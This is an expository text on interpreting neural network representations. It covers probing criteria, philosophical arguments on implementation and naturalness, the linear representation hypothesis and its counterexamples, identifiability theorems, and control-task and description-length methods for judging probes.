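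An ordinary probe tests the information condition. The mutual information between $Z$ and $h$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that knowing $h$ removes, and a probe's average prediction error on held-out data, measured as cross-entropy, sets a lower limit on it:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge H(Z) - L_{\text{probe}}.$$

If half of the subjects are singular, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then guarantees at least 0.8 bits of information about $Z$.

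To test whether a model uses information about a property $Z$, a researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about $Z$ while their predictions about other properties stay about the same. If the model was using the information, its output should get worse in a way related to $Z$. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes these to 50% each, the model was using it. If the model instead switches to "was" with 99% probability, the intervention has disturbed something else, probably tense.

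The test for misrepresentation starts with an error the model makes. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties alone. If the model now classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. Under this test, a mistake is more than disagreement with a label, because correcting the state must also improve the model's performance.

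The conditions detect mixed content largely by requiring that an intervention leave other properties alone. For example, the score $T + 0.5N$ combines a reviewer's verdict on service with half the verdict on food. If it is the network's only record of either verdict, lowering it to remove praise for the service also lowers a linear probe's estimate of the food verdict. The intervention then fails the requirement because the score isn't specific to service. The researcher discovers this only if someone has trained a probe for food. Harding recommends testing many properties, since extra probes take little compute, but concedes that nobody can test them all. Where two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention separates them, she says it may be genuinely indeterminate which one the activations represent. So the conditions make the problem of many contents easier to investigate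 but don't solve it.

Not every account includes all three conditions. Yetman has no separate condition for misrepresentation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats such a condition as redundant for representations of truth, since anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value.

Geiger and colleagues apply the conditions to a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces, and must judge whether the relation within each pair (same or different) is the same for both pairs. A natural algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the shapes match, and $B_2$, whether the faces match, and compares the two. $B_2$ meets all three conditions for "the faces have the same expression" because it tracks that fact, the final answer depends on it, and setting it to "different" while both faces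 smile produces a wrong answer. In a neural network trained on the task, the researchers could not find groups of individual neurons that played these roles, but they found $B_1$ and $B_2$ after rotating the activation space, which is a linear map.

The networks people study rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Suppose two different faces put a network into its usual state for "same", and it answers wrongly. It is natural to say that the state misrepresents the faces, but the network would perfectly match an algorithm with a built-in exception for those two faces. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we prefer some descriptions to others that fit the behaviour better. The most obvious reason to prefer a worse-fitting description is that it is simpler.

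### Some mapping always exists

A famous argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrates what happens without such a preference. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside influences such as gravity and radiation keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its states in the seven successive minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$. Now define

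$$a = s_1 \text{ or } s_3 \text{ or } s_5 \text{ or } s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \text{ or } s_4 \text{ or } s_6.$$

The rock goes through states a, b, a, b, a, b, a as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for features. If a network's activations differ on every review in a collection, a lookup table can map them to any labels.

Chalmers objects that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. If something had put the rock into state a at another moment, it would have had to go into b, and Putnam's construction doesn't ensure this. Held-out data guard against lookup tables in a similar way. But Chalmers then shows that his requirement is too weak. An object can meet it for any machine of this kind if it has one part that reliably steps through a sequence, like a clock, and another that stays wherever someone sets it, like a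 dial. Each dial setting starts a separate run of the clock, and one can label the runs to reproduce every transition of the machine, including those that never occur. He therefore looks for stricter requirements on how the object's parts correspond to the machine's. Even these may not suffice for neural networks because, by a 2025 theorem, unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to almost any large enough network that solves the task.

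Another response is that the definitions of a and b are illegitimate because "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" isn't a real kind of state, just a list drawn up to get the desired result. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states can support this objection. The philosopher David Lewis thought there was such a distinction. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that things that share a natural property genuinely resemble one another, while most properties are arbitrary groupings. On his view, naturalness comes in degrees and helps to fix meaning, so when several properties fit how people use a word, the more natural one is the better candidate. For example, every review so far that is "favourable" is also "favourable if written before 2030 and unfavourable otherwise", but Lewis's view implies that "favourable" means the first property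 because it is more natural.

### Whether naturalness favours linear maps

Lewis's idea of naturalness is mainly about which properties are good candidates for being meant, whereas linearity describes how a property relates to a set of activations. A linear map is therefore not necessarily a natural one, and a linear match does not by itself show what a state means. If naturalness means having a short definition in basic terms, a nonlinear map is often more natural than a linear one. For example, the square of a single activation is nonlinear and takes a few words to define, whereas a weighted sum of 4,096 activations with unrelated weights is linear but needs an extremely long definition.

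Whether a map is linear also depends partly on the scale a person uses to label the concept. A feature proportional to a sound's level in decibels is not a linear function of the sound's intensity, because every extra 10 decibels multiplies the intensity by ten. Both scales measure the same sound, and a relation that is monotone on one is monotone on the other.

A preference for natural concepts does not prevent wrong names either. "Service" is a more natural property than "service plus half of food", so where food and service always agree in the data, the preference selects "service" even for the mixed score, where it is wrong. The preference suits words because speakers share an interest in natural categories. Training leads a network to track a natural category only if it helps with the task, and Harding expects some of the properties models track to be alien to us.

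The way a particular network works can justify linear maps. Harding requires a probe to be linear when it stands in for the rest of a model, though she treats this requirement as open to revision. She cites evidence that even highly nonlinear models may decode information linearly. She distinguishes this use of probes from using them to locate information. A linear probe may correctly identify the layer where a property becomes easy to extract, even if the rest of the model processes that property nonlinearly.

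Geiger and colleagues offer a further defence based on prediction. They count a network as implementing an algorithm under any mapping, however contrived, but deny that every such claim explains much. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do with new inputs, which is more likely if the mapping follows how the network encodes information. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether models would succeed on altered versions of a task. They regard this as a partial motivation for linear maps and expect some networks to need other kinds.

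On this view, we should judge both a linear map and the name by whether they support predictions. Suppose a child can compare shapes and faces. If $B_2$ represents sameness, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided the child can tell the directions apart. If the child fails, $B_2$ represents at best sameness within a narrower range of things, even though it matched "same" on every trial with faces.

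## Theory and tests of whether networks encode concepts linearly

Linear maps are easier to justify if networks store concepts linearly. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do, and researchers often cite it to justify linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that researchers used it to mean different things.

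### Strong, weak and causal versions

The strong version of the hypothesis holds that every variable a network uses has its own direction in the space of activations, while the weak version holds only that some do. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows any given concept to lack a direction. According to Lee and colleagues, most papers rely on the weak version. It gives them little support, because finding a direction for gender in one model does not establish that another model has a direction for sarcasm.

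In the causal version, all pairs of words or texts that differ only in a given concept, such as "king" and "queen", should differ along the same direction. Moving the activations along that direction should change the concept in the output.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a claim about the whole state of a network. Each concept in the input has its own vector $c_i$, and the activations $h$ are their sum:

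$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n.$$

On this account, the network builds its activations by summing vectors, including the same "positive sentiment" vector for every favourable review. A successful probe establishes only the weaker claim that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the concept.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many local ones. Each local hypothesis should specify a model, a place in the model, a concept and a dataset. It holds if some linear map predicts the concept from the activations with an average error below a stated limit. Whether the network uses the concept is a separate question, and testing it requires an intervention. Older research shows why the dataset matters. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", but scored below 30% on a larger collection.

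### What the output layer guarantees

The best-known theoretical argument starts from the last step of a language model. The model has turned the text so far, $x$, into a list of activations $\lambda(x)$. It also has a list of weights $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

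$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y'))}.$$

The denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

A language model's choice between "queen" and "king" depends on a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, however complicated the earlier layers are. This is true of any two words, even unrelated ones. For the concept of gender to be linear, roughly the same weights must also determine the choice between "woman" and "man".

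Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three ideas that researchers had been calling linear representation:

- **Subspace:** the differences $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ and so on all point in one direction, $\bar\gamma$.
- **Measurement:** a weighted sum of the activations predicts the concept.
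- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They proved that if every pair's difference is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma$, then the log-odds for every pair are a positive multiple of $\lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma$, so $\bar\gamma$ works as a set of probe weights. To intervene on a concept, they need a vector $v$ with $v \cdot \bar\gamma > 0$ for that concept and $v \cdot \bar\gamma = 0$ for every concept that can vary freely alongside it. Adding $v$ to the activations then raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting, say, the odds of a capital letter.

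These results apply only to the last layer and to yes-or-no concepts that the next word reveals with certainty. They also depend on the assumption that a concept's word pairs share a direction. Park and colleagues tested whether real word pairs do so in Meta's language model LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts, including verb forms, language pairs such as French and Spanish, and how common a word is. They estimated each concept's direction from all its word pairs except one, then checked how well the remaining pair lined up with it, compared with 100,000 random pairs. The concept's own pairs lined up substantially better for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

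The word-pair directions also worked on whole texts. The French–Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the male–female direction did not. Adding a gender vector to the activations for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" and left the odds of "King" against "king" about the same. Most probing studies don't check whether other concepts stay unchanged in this way, although this check covers only the concepts tried.

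### Why training might line the pairs up

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why the differences should be parallel. In their simplified model of language, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next word determines all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

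Suppose that whenever a text leaves gender open, the odds of a male word over its female counterpart are 3 to 2, for royals and commoners alike. A model that has learned these odds satisfies

$$\lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{king}) - \gamma(\text{queen})\big) = \log 1.5 = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{man}) - \gamma(\text{woman})\big)$$

for every such text. Any discrepancy between the two differences is therefore at right angles to the activations of all these texts, and within the space that those activations span, the differences are identical. The argument needs the odds to be constant, as they are when concepts are statistically independent. Jiang and colleagues consider this too strict for real language, where the odds of a man differ between monarchs and nurses.

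Their other argument uses texts that make the gender clear. After a text about a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero, but the exponential function never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing $\lambda(x) \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$. Training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Mathematicians had already shown that, in problems like this one, gradient descent turns the difference $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ towards the direction that separates the "female" texts from the "male" ones by the widest margin. That direction depends on the texts' activations and not on the word pair, so the difference for "woman" and "man" ends up pointing the same way.

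The proof covers a small part of the real training problem. It assumes two contexts that determine one concept and nothing else, fixed activations, a simplified error function and unlimited training time. A companion theorem allows the activations to change too, if all the vectors start with equal lengths and at right angles. In simulations with three to seven randomly related concepts, the vector differences for each concept had average cosines (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.97 or more, even without those starting conditions. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same book passages aligned best with word pairs for related language concepts, but with lower cosines than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

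Both arguments concern concepts that are expressed in the choice of a single word. They give less reason to expect a direction for a concept like a reviewer's opinion of the service, which affects many words in a review but isn't a property of any one of them.

The theorems also concern only the last layer, so they can't yet justify a linear probe in the middle of a network, where linear structure is often clearest. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probes and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers, and one in which both worked best at layer 15 of 28 for concepts including hallucination, refusal and truthfulness. Most of the nonlinear encodings in their survey come from studies of the last layer. They list the reason for this difference as an open problem.

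### Agreement up to a linear transformation

Identifiability results address whether two networks that make the same predictions must have the same activations, without assuming anything about concepts. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for any two such networks with the softmax output described above, the activations must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation.

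The proof is short. Let the networks have $M$ activations each, $\lambda$ in one and $\lambda'$ in the other. If they give the same probabilities, they give the same log-odds for any two words $a$ and $b$:

$$\big(\gamma'(a) - \gamma'(b)\big) \cdot \lambda'(x) = \big(\gamma(a) - \gamma(b)\big) \cdot \lambda(x).$$

Take $M$ pairs of words and make their differences the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L$. The $M$ equations become $L'^\top \lambda'(x) = L^\top \lambda(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

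$$\lambda'(x) = A\,\lambda(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top.$$

Because the matrix $A$ is the same for every text, a concept that a linear probe can read from one network can also be read linearly from the other.

Invertibility requires enough variety among the outputs, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least $M + 1$ possible outputs, so a language model with tens of thousands of words can meet it, but a sentiment classifier with two outputs and hundreds of activations cannot. The theorem also requires identical predictions, which separately trained networks only approximate. Roeder and colleagues trained two small networks, each with two activations, on the same text and found that a linear transformation brought one network's activations close to the other's.

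*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) dropped the diversity condition and the requirement that both networks have equally many activations. Equivalent networks then need to match only in the part of the activations that affects the output. Suppose a network has three activations, but every word has a weight of zero on the third. The third activation could equal the sentiment of the text in one network, its square in another and noise in a third, and all three networks would make the same predictions. A linear probe for sentiment might succeed on the first and fail on the others. Under suitable conditions, however, a linear property that is tied to the predictions holds in all equivalent networks or in none. The paper's example is whether a text is in English. If the model answers "yes" or "no" when that question is appended to the text, its predictions depend on whether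 the text is in English, and a linear boundary separates English from non-English texts in every equivalent network.

These theorems explain why linear structure found in one network should recur in others. They don't establish that any particular concept is linear, and they leave a great deal open about names. Take the verdicts on service, $T$, and food, $N$, again. Network 1 stores them in separate activations, $z_1 = T$ and $z_2 = N$. Network 2 has the same activations after a rotation:

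$$z'_1 = 0.8T + 0.6N, \qquad z'_2 = -0.6T + 0.8N.$$

| Service $T$ | Food $N$ | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) |

If we rotate the weights for the words too, the predictions don't change. Suppose the word "attentive" has weights (2, 0) in Network 1, which rotate to (1.6, −1.2) in Network 2. For a review that praises everything, Network 1 computes $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 2$, and Network 2 computes $1.4 \times 1.6 - 0.2 \times 1.2 = 2$.

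A linear probe recovers service perfectly from both networks, since $0.8z'_1 - 0.6z'_2 = T$ in Network 2. But each activation depends on only one concept in Network 1 and on both concepts in Network 2. A researcher who looked at single activations would still find a match for service in Network 2, because a cut-off of 0.7 on $z'_1$ separates good service from bad without error. That activation is another mixed score, equal to $0.8(T + 0.75N)$, so "service" would be the wrong name for it. The sentiment unit shows that training sometimes puts a concept largely on one activation, but identifiability does not explain why, because the two networks are equivalent under the theorem.

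A linear transformation can stretch a space, changing the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should therefore state which changes to a representation they regard as mere changes of description. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, provide an example. Their attention layers compare vectors called queries and keys by taking their dot products. In a standard transformer, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and making the compensating change to the keys leaves every output the same, but can change the angles between keys. Two sets of weights can therefore compute the same function but have different angles between their keys.

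### An argument from architecture

A transformer's intermediate layers, like its output layer, read activations through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, use this to argue that linear structure is necessary. Each layer adds its result to a vector of activations called the residual stream, and attention layers copy information from this vector with matrices that don't depend on the text. If a later linear map recovers a concept from the residual stream, it uses the same weights $w$ for every text. Any part of the vector at right angles to $w$ doesn't affect the result, so the relevant information lies along a direction that is the same for all texts.

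The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem is correct but proves less than its name suggests. It counts a concept as communicated by the network only if a linear map can recover it. It therefore shows that concepts the network reads linearly have a fixed linear readout, but not which concepts those are. A transformer also has nonlinear units, which can combine several weighted sums to recover a concept that no single sum contains.

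An experiment by Saurez and colleagues shows that a network with a nonlinear output layer can develop linear structure but doesn't need it. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers in arithmetic modulo 97, where results wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours, and replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

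In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly later layers respond along probes' directions for 12 concepts, at 19 points during the training of two Pythia language models. They calculated how sensitive the prediction error was to small changes along each probe's directions, then subtracted the same figure for probes trained on random labels. Decodability usually rose and then levelled off. For parts of speech and categories of noun, sensitivity peaked early and then fell, while the probes stayed accurate. Probe accuracy therefore does not track how much the predictions depend on small changes along the probe's directions.

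### Lines, circles and onions

The network trained on Othello games, called Othello-GPT, supplied one of the early tests. Linear probes did poorly on black and white but reached 99% on "mine" and "yours", at the fourth of seven layers. Some algebra shows how both results can come from one network. Let $m$ be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and 0 otherwise. For an occupied square, the piece is black exactly when

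$$1 - m - t + 2mt = 1.$$

Colour is the product $mt$ of ownership $m$ and turn $t$, so no weighted sum of the two can give it. A network that stores ownership and turn linearly therefore has all the information about colour but no direction for it. This makes the strong version harder to refute than it first appears, since when a linear probe fails, a defender can always look for another set of variables.

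Days of the week are a better counterexample, because the natural description of the concept is itself circular. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. In an ideal version, day $k$ has the activations

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

so moving forward by a day is a rotation by about 51 degrees. No single direction preserves this order, because a line has two ends and the week has none. Yao and colleagues point out that the circle still lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace. It therefore refutes the claim that every concept is a direction, but not the claim that every concept has a linear subspace.

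Ordinary probes could miss the circle formed by the days of the week. If we score each day by how far it lies in Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A cut-off at 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly, and the same method works for every other day. These seven perfect probes would suggest seven separate features, one for each day, even though all seven days share one circle. The "Monday" feature is more than half as strong on Tuesday as on Monday, and increasing it pushes the state towards one side of the circle rather than affecting Monday alone. Dictionary latents for curved concepts have the same problem.

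A linear readout can't recover a token's position from the "onion" code. Some recurrent networks, which process a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, encode position in concentric layers, as distance from a centre. Suppose position 1 includes the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and position 2 includes (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The outputs of any linear map, even with a constant added, have the same average for both pairs, equal to its output at the centre, so it can't output 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. For an activation $(z_1, z_2)$, the nonlinear formula $\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$ gives the position exactly.

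The survey's other counterexamples include spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table. It also lists many concepts with linear directions, including sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. Together the studies refute the claim that every concept a network uses has a single direction, but they do not show which concepts do. How often two things occur together in the training text partly predicts whether a model encodes their relation linearly. Models tend to encode frequent relations linearly, such as the one between a country and its capital. The same linear method fails for rarer relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, even when the model has learned the facts well. Lee and colleagues consider it unresolved whether frequency causes the difference.

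### Concepts at right angles

If the directions for gender and language are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change a reading taken along the other. But angles depend on how we measure them, and training doesn't determine which measure to use. Multiplying all the activations $\lambda$ by an invertible matrix and making the opposite change to the word weights $\gamma$ leaves the predictions the same but can change the angles. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore not enough on their own to show that a network keeps concepts separate.

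Park and colleagues therefore chose a measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. They estimated it from the spread of LLaMA-2's word weights across the vocabulary:

$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v.$$

The directions for most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another. The exceptions were related concepts, which formed clusters, one of verb concepts and another of language pairs.

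*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) found the same near-perpendicularity almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. Rescaling by the spread of the data can add to the effect. Similarly, in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, even concepts that depended on each other ended up nearly perpendicular.

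We would therefore expect a near-zero cosine between "sentiment" and "gender" even if someone had attached the two names to random directions. The clusters of related concepts are more informative, because random directions would not produce them.

### The direction that encodes and the direction that predicts

Even where a concept does have a direction, a probe may not find it. Suppose a network has two activations, $z_1 = T + 0.5N$ and $z_2 = N$, with $T$ for service and $N$ for food as before. The additive version of the hypothesis holds exactly:

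$$(z_1, z_2) = T\,(1, 0) + N\,(0.5, 1).$$

The network encodes service along (1, 0), because improving only the service moves the activations in that direction. But a probe with weights (1, 0) would return $z_1$, which also rises when the food improves. To read service alone, a probe must subtract the food's contribution, as in $T = z_1 - 0.5z_2$, so its weights are (1, −0.5).

Yao and colleagues explain why displacements and probe weights are different kinds of object. If we change coordinates by multiplying the activations by a matrix $A$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$, but probe weights $w$ must become $(A^\top)^{-1}w$ to give the same readings. No rule for turning weights into displacements works in all coordinate systems unless we also choose a measure of angle and length. Computers store both as lists of the same length, and researchers often use one as the other. In the example network,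 adding the probe weights (1, −0.5) to the activations raises the reading for service by 1.25 and lowers the reading for food by 0.5. The network might seem to associate good service with bad food, but the effect comes entirely from using weights as a displacement.

Probe weights also depend on the labelled data. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender. Their directions avoid this because they come from pairs such as "king" and "roi", which differ in language but not gender. But no pair of words isolates a concept such as a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) sets out criteria for finding a concept's linear subspace. These criteria allow for correlated attributes and use the language model's own probabilities instead of a separate classification task. Erasing the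 resulting subspaces removed most of the information about whether a verb is singular or plural, and about some opinions on particular aspects of restaurants.

In the worst case, the labelled data don't determine which direction is correct. Suppose service and food always agree in the collected reviews. The example network then has only two states, (0, 0) and (1.5, 1), and any weights with $1.5w_1 + w_2 = 1$ predict service perfectly. These include the correct weights, (1, −0.5), but also (0, 1), which depend only on food. Researchers often choose among such weights by penalising large ones, and the smallest weights that fit are about (0.46, 0.31). A probe with these weights responds by 0.46 to a change in service and by 0.54 to a change in food. The probe therefore responds more to food than to service, even though service has a direction in this network and the probe predicts it without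 error on held-out reviews from the same collection.

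## Experiments on how complex a probe may be

Penalising large weights is one way to keep a probe simple. Researchers who study language models usually want simple probes because a powerful probe might itself compute the concept from whatever information about the text the activations preserve. Most of the arguments about how to rule this out date from 2019 to 2021, when language models were much smaller than today's. The problem has returned because researchers now use whole language models as probes.

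### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their concept was part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For comparison, they built a control task by drawing a random label for every word in the vocabulary and keeping it fixed. If "cat" drew label 12, then every "cat" counted as a 12, whatever the sentence. No rule connects these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The researchers defined

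$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

The probes were trained on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, for about 40,000 sentences. Some probes had a hidden layer, a row of nonlinear units between input and output.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
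| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the probe used nearly all the extra capacity to memorise. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, which means linearity alone doesn't prevent memorising.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but the linear probe's selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because a probe can more easily identify the word there.

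The method assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by probing the language model GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights. If the assumption were right, accuracy on the random labels would be about the same for both models. They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a method called prompting, which trains a series of vectors to place in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label.

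| Probe | Real labels, GPT-2 | Control labels, GPT-2 | Real labels, reset copy | Control labels, reset copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell for every method, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Training probably makes words easier to recognise from the activations, which would explain the fall. The two kinds of control also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the reset copy it hardly does better than always guessing the most common label, which suggests that it learns the least. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that a probe is learning the task by itself, but it doesn't measure how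 much the probe learns.

### The argument for the most powerful probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the concept. A probe's error sets a lower limit on mutual information, and Harding uses the same limit in her test for information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter limit, so deliberately using a weak one only makes the estimate worse.

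Their argument also raises doubts about probing itself. Let $X$ be a sentence, $C$ a concept such as part of speech, and $h(X)$ the activations. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on data can add information about something else. Since the activations are calculated from the sentence,

$$I(C; X) \ge I(C; h(X)).$$

Now assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. This is a mild assumption, because activations are long lists of finely graded numbers. Someone could then, in principle, calculate the sentence back from the activations, and the inequality also holds in that direction:

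$$I(C; h(X)) \ge I(C; X).$$

The activations must therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of a network with random weights, provided it kept sentences distinct. We would learn from a perfect probe how well sentences determine grammar, but nothing about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues then compared activations from BERT, another language model from 2018, with vectors from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. They trained powerful probes for 11 languages. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of them, and by less than 9%. For dependency labels, such as whether a word is the subject of a verb, the gain was at most 12%. In some languages the measured gain was negative (−4.2% for parts of speech in Turkish), although their theory rules this out for perfect probes. They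 attributed this discrepancy to limited training data. Their results therefore depended on how easily a probe could learn from the activations, and they urged others to find a rigorous definition of this "ease of extraction".

They also objected to penalising probes for memorising, since people who learn a language must also memorise words. The choice of control was less contentious, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that randomising the labels and randomising the representation are equivalent controls. The deeper disagreement was about what a probe's accuracy is supposed to measure.

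Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain text, because mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the document is to decrypt. Giving each sentence its own serial number would also preserve all the information about grammar, though nobody could work out the grammar from the numbers without a list of the sentences. A network that turns text into a more convenient form does something useful without adding information, and a different measure is needed to capture that.

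### Measuring the effort

One answer is to count the cost of the probe as well as its mistakes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe, followed by whatever he needs to correct its predictions. For labels $c_i$ and activations $h_i$, the total is

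$$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(c_i \mid h_i),$$

where $p(c_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. An accurate probe makes the sum small, and a simple one makes $L(\text{probe})$ small.

In an example with invented numbers, Alice has 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and each probe weight takes 8 bits to send. If a probe is right 90% of the time and assigns each prediction a probability of 90%, encoding the labels takes an average of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits per label.

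| Invented example | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the probe | 10 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Bits for the probe | 80 | 800 |
| Bits for the labels | 469 | 286 |
| Total | 549 | 1,086 |

The probe on layer B is more accurate, but Alice would do better to send the labels directly, which takes 1,000 bits. Layer A makes sentiment easier to extract.

Something similar happened in Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. A probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the random labels had a longer description length, taking 267 kilobits to send compared with 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight cases, but their description length was never shorter. The training method also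 removed units that added more bits than they saved. It cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

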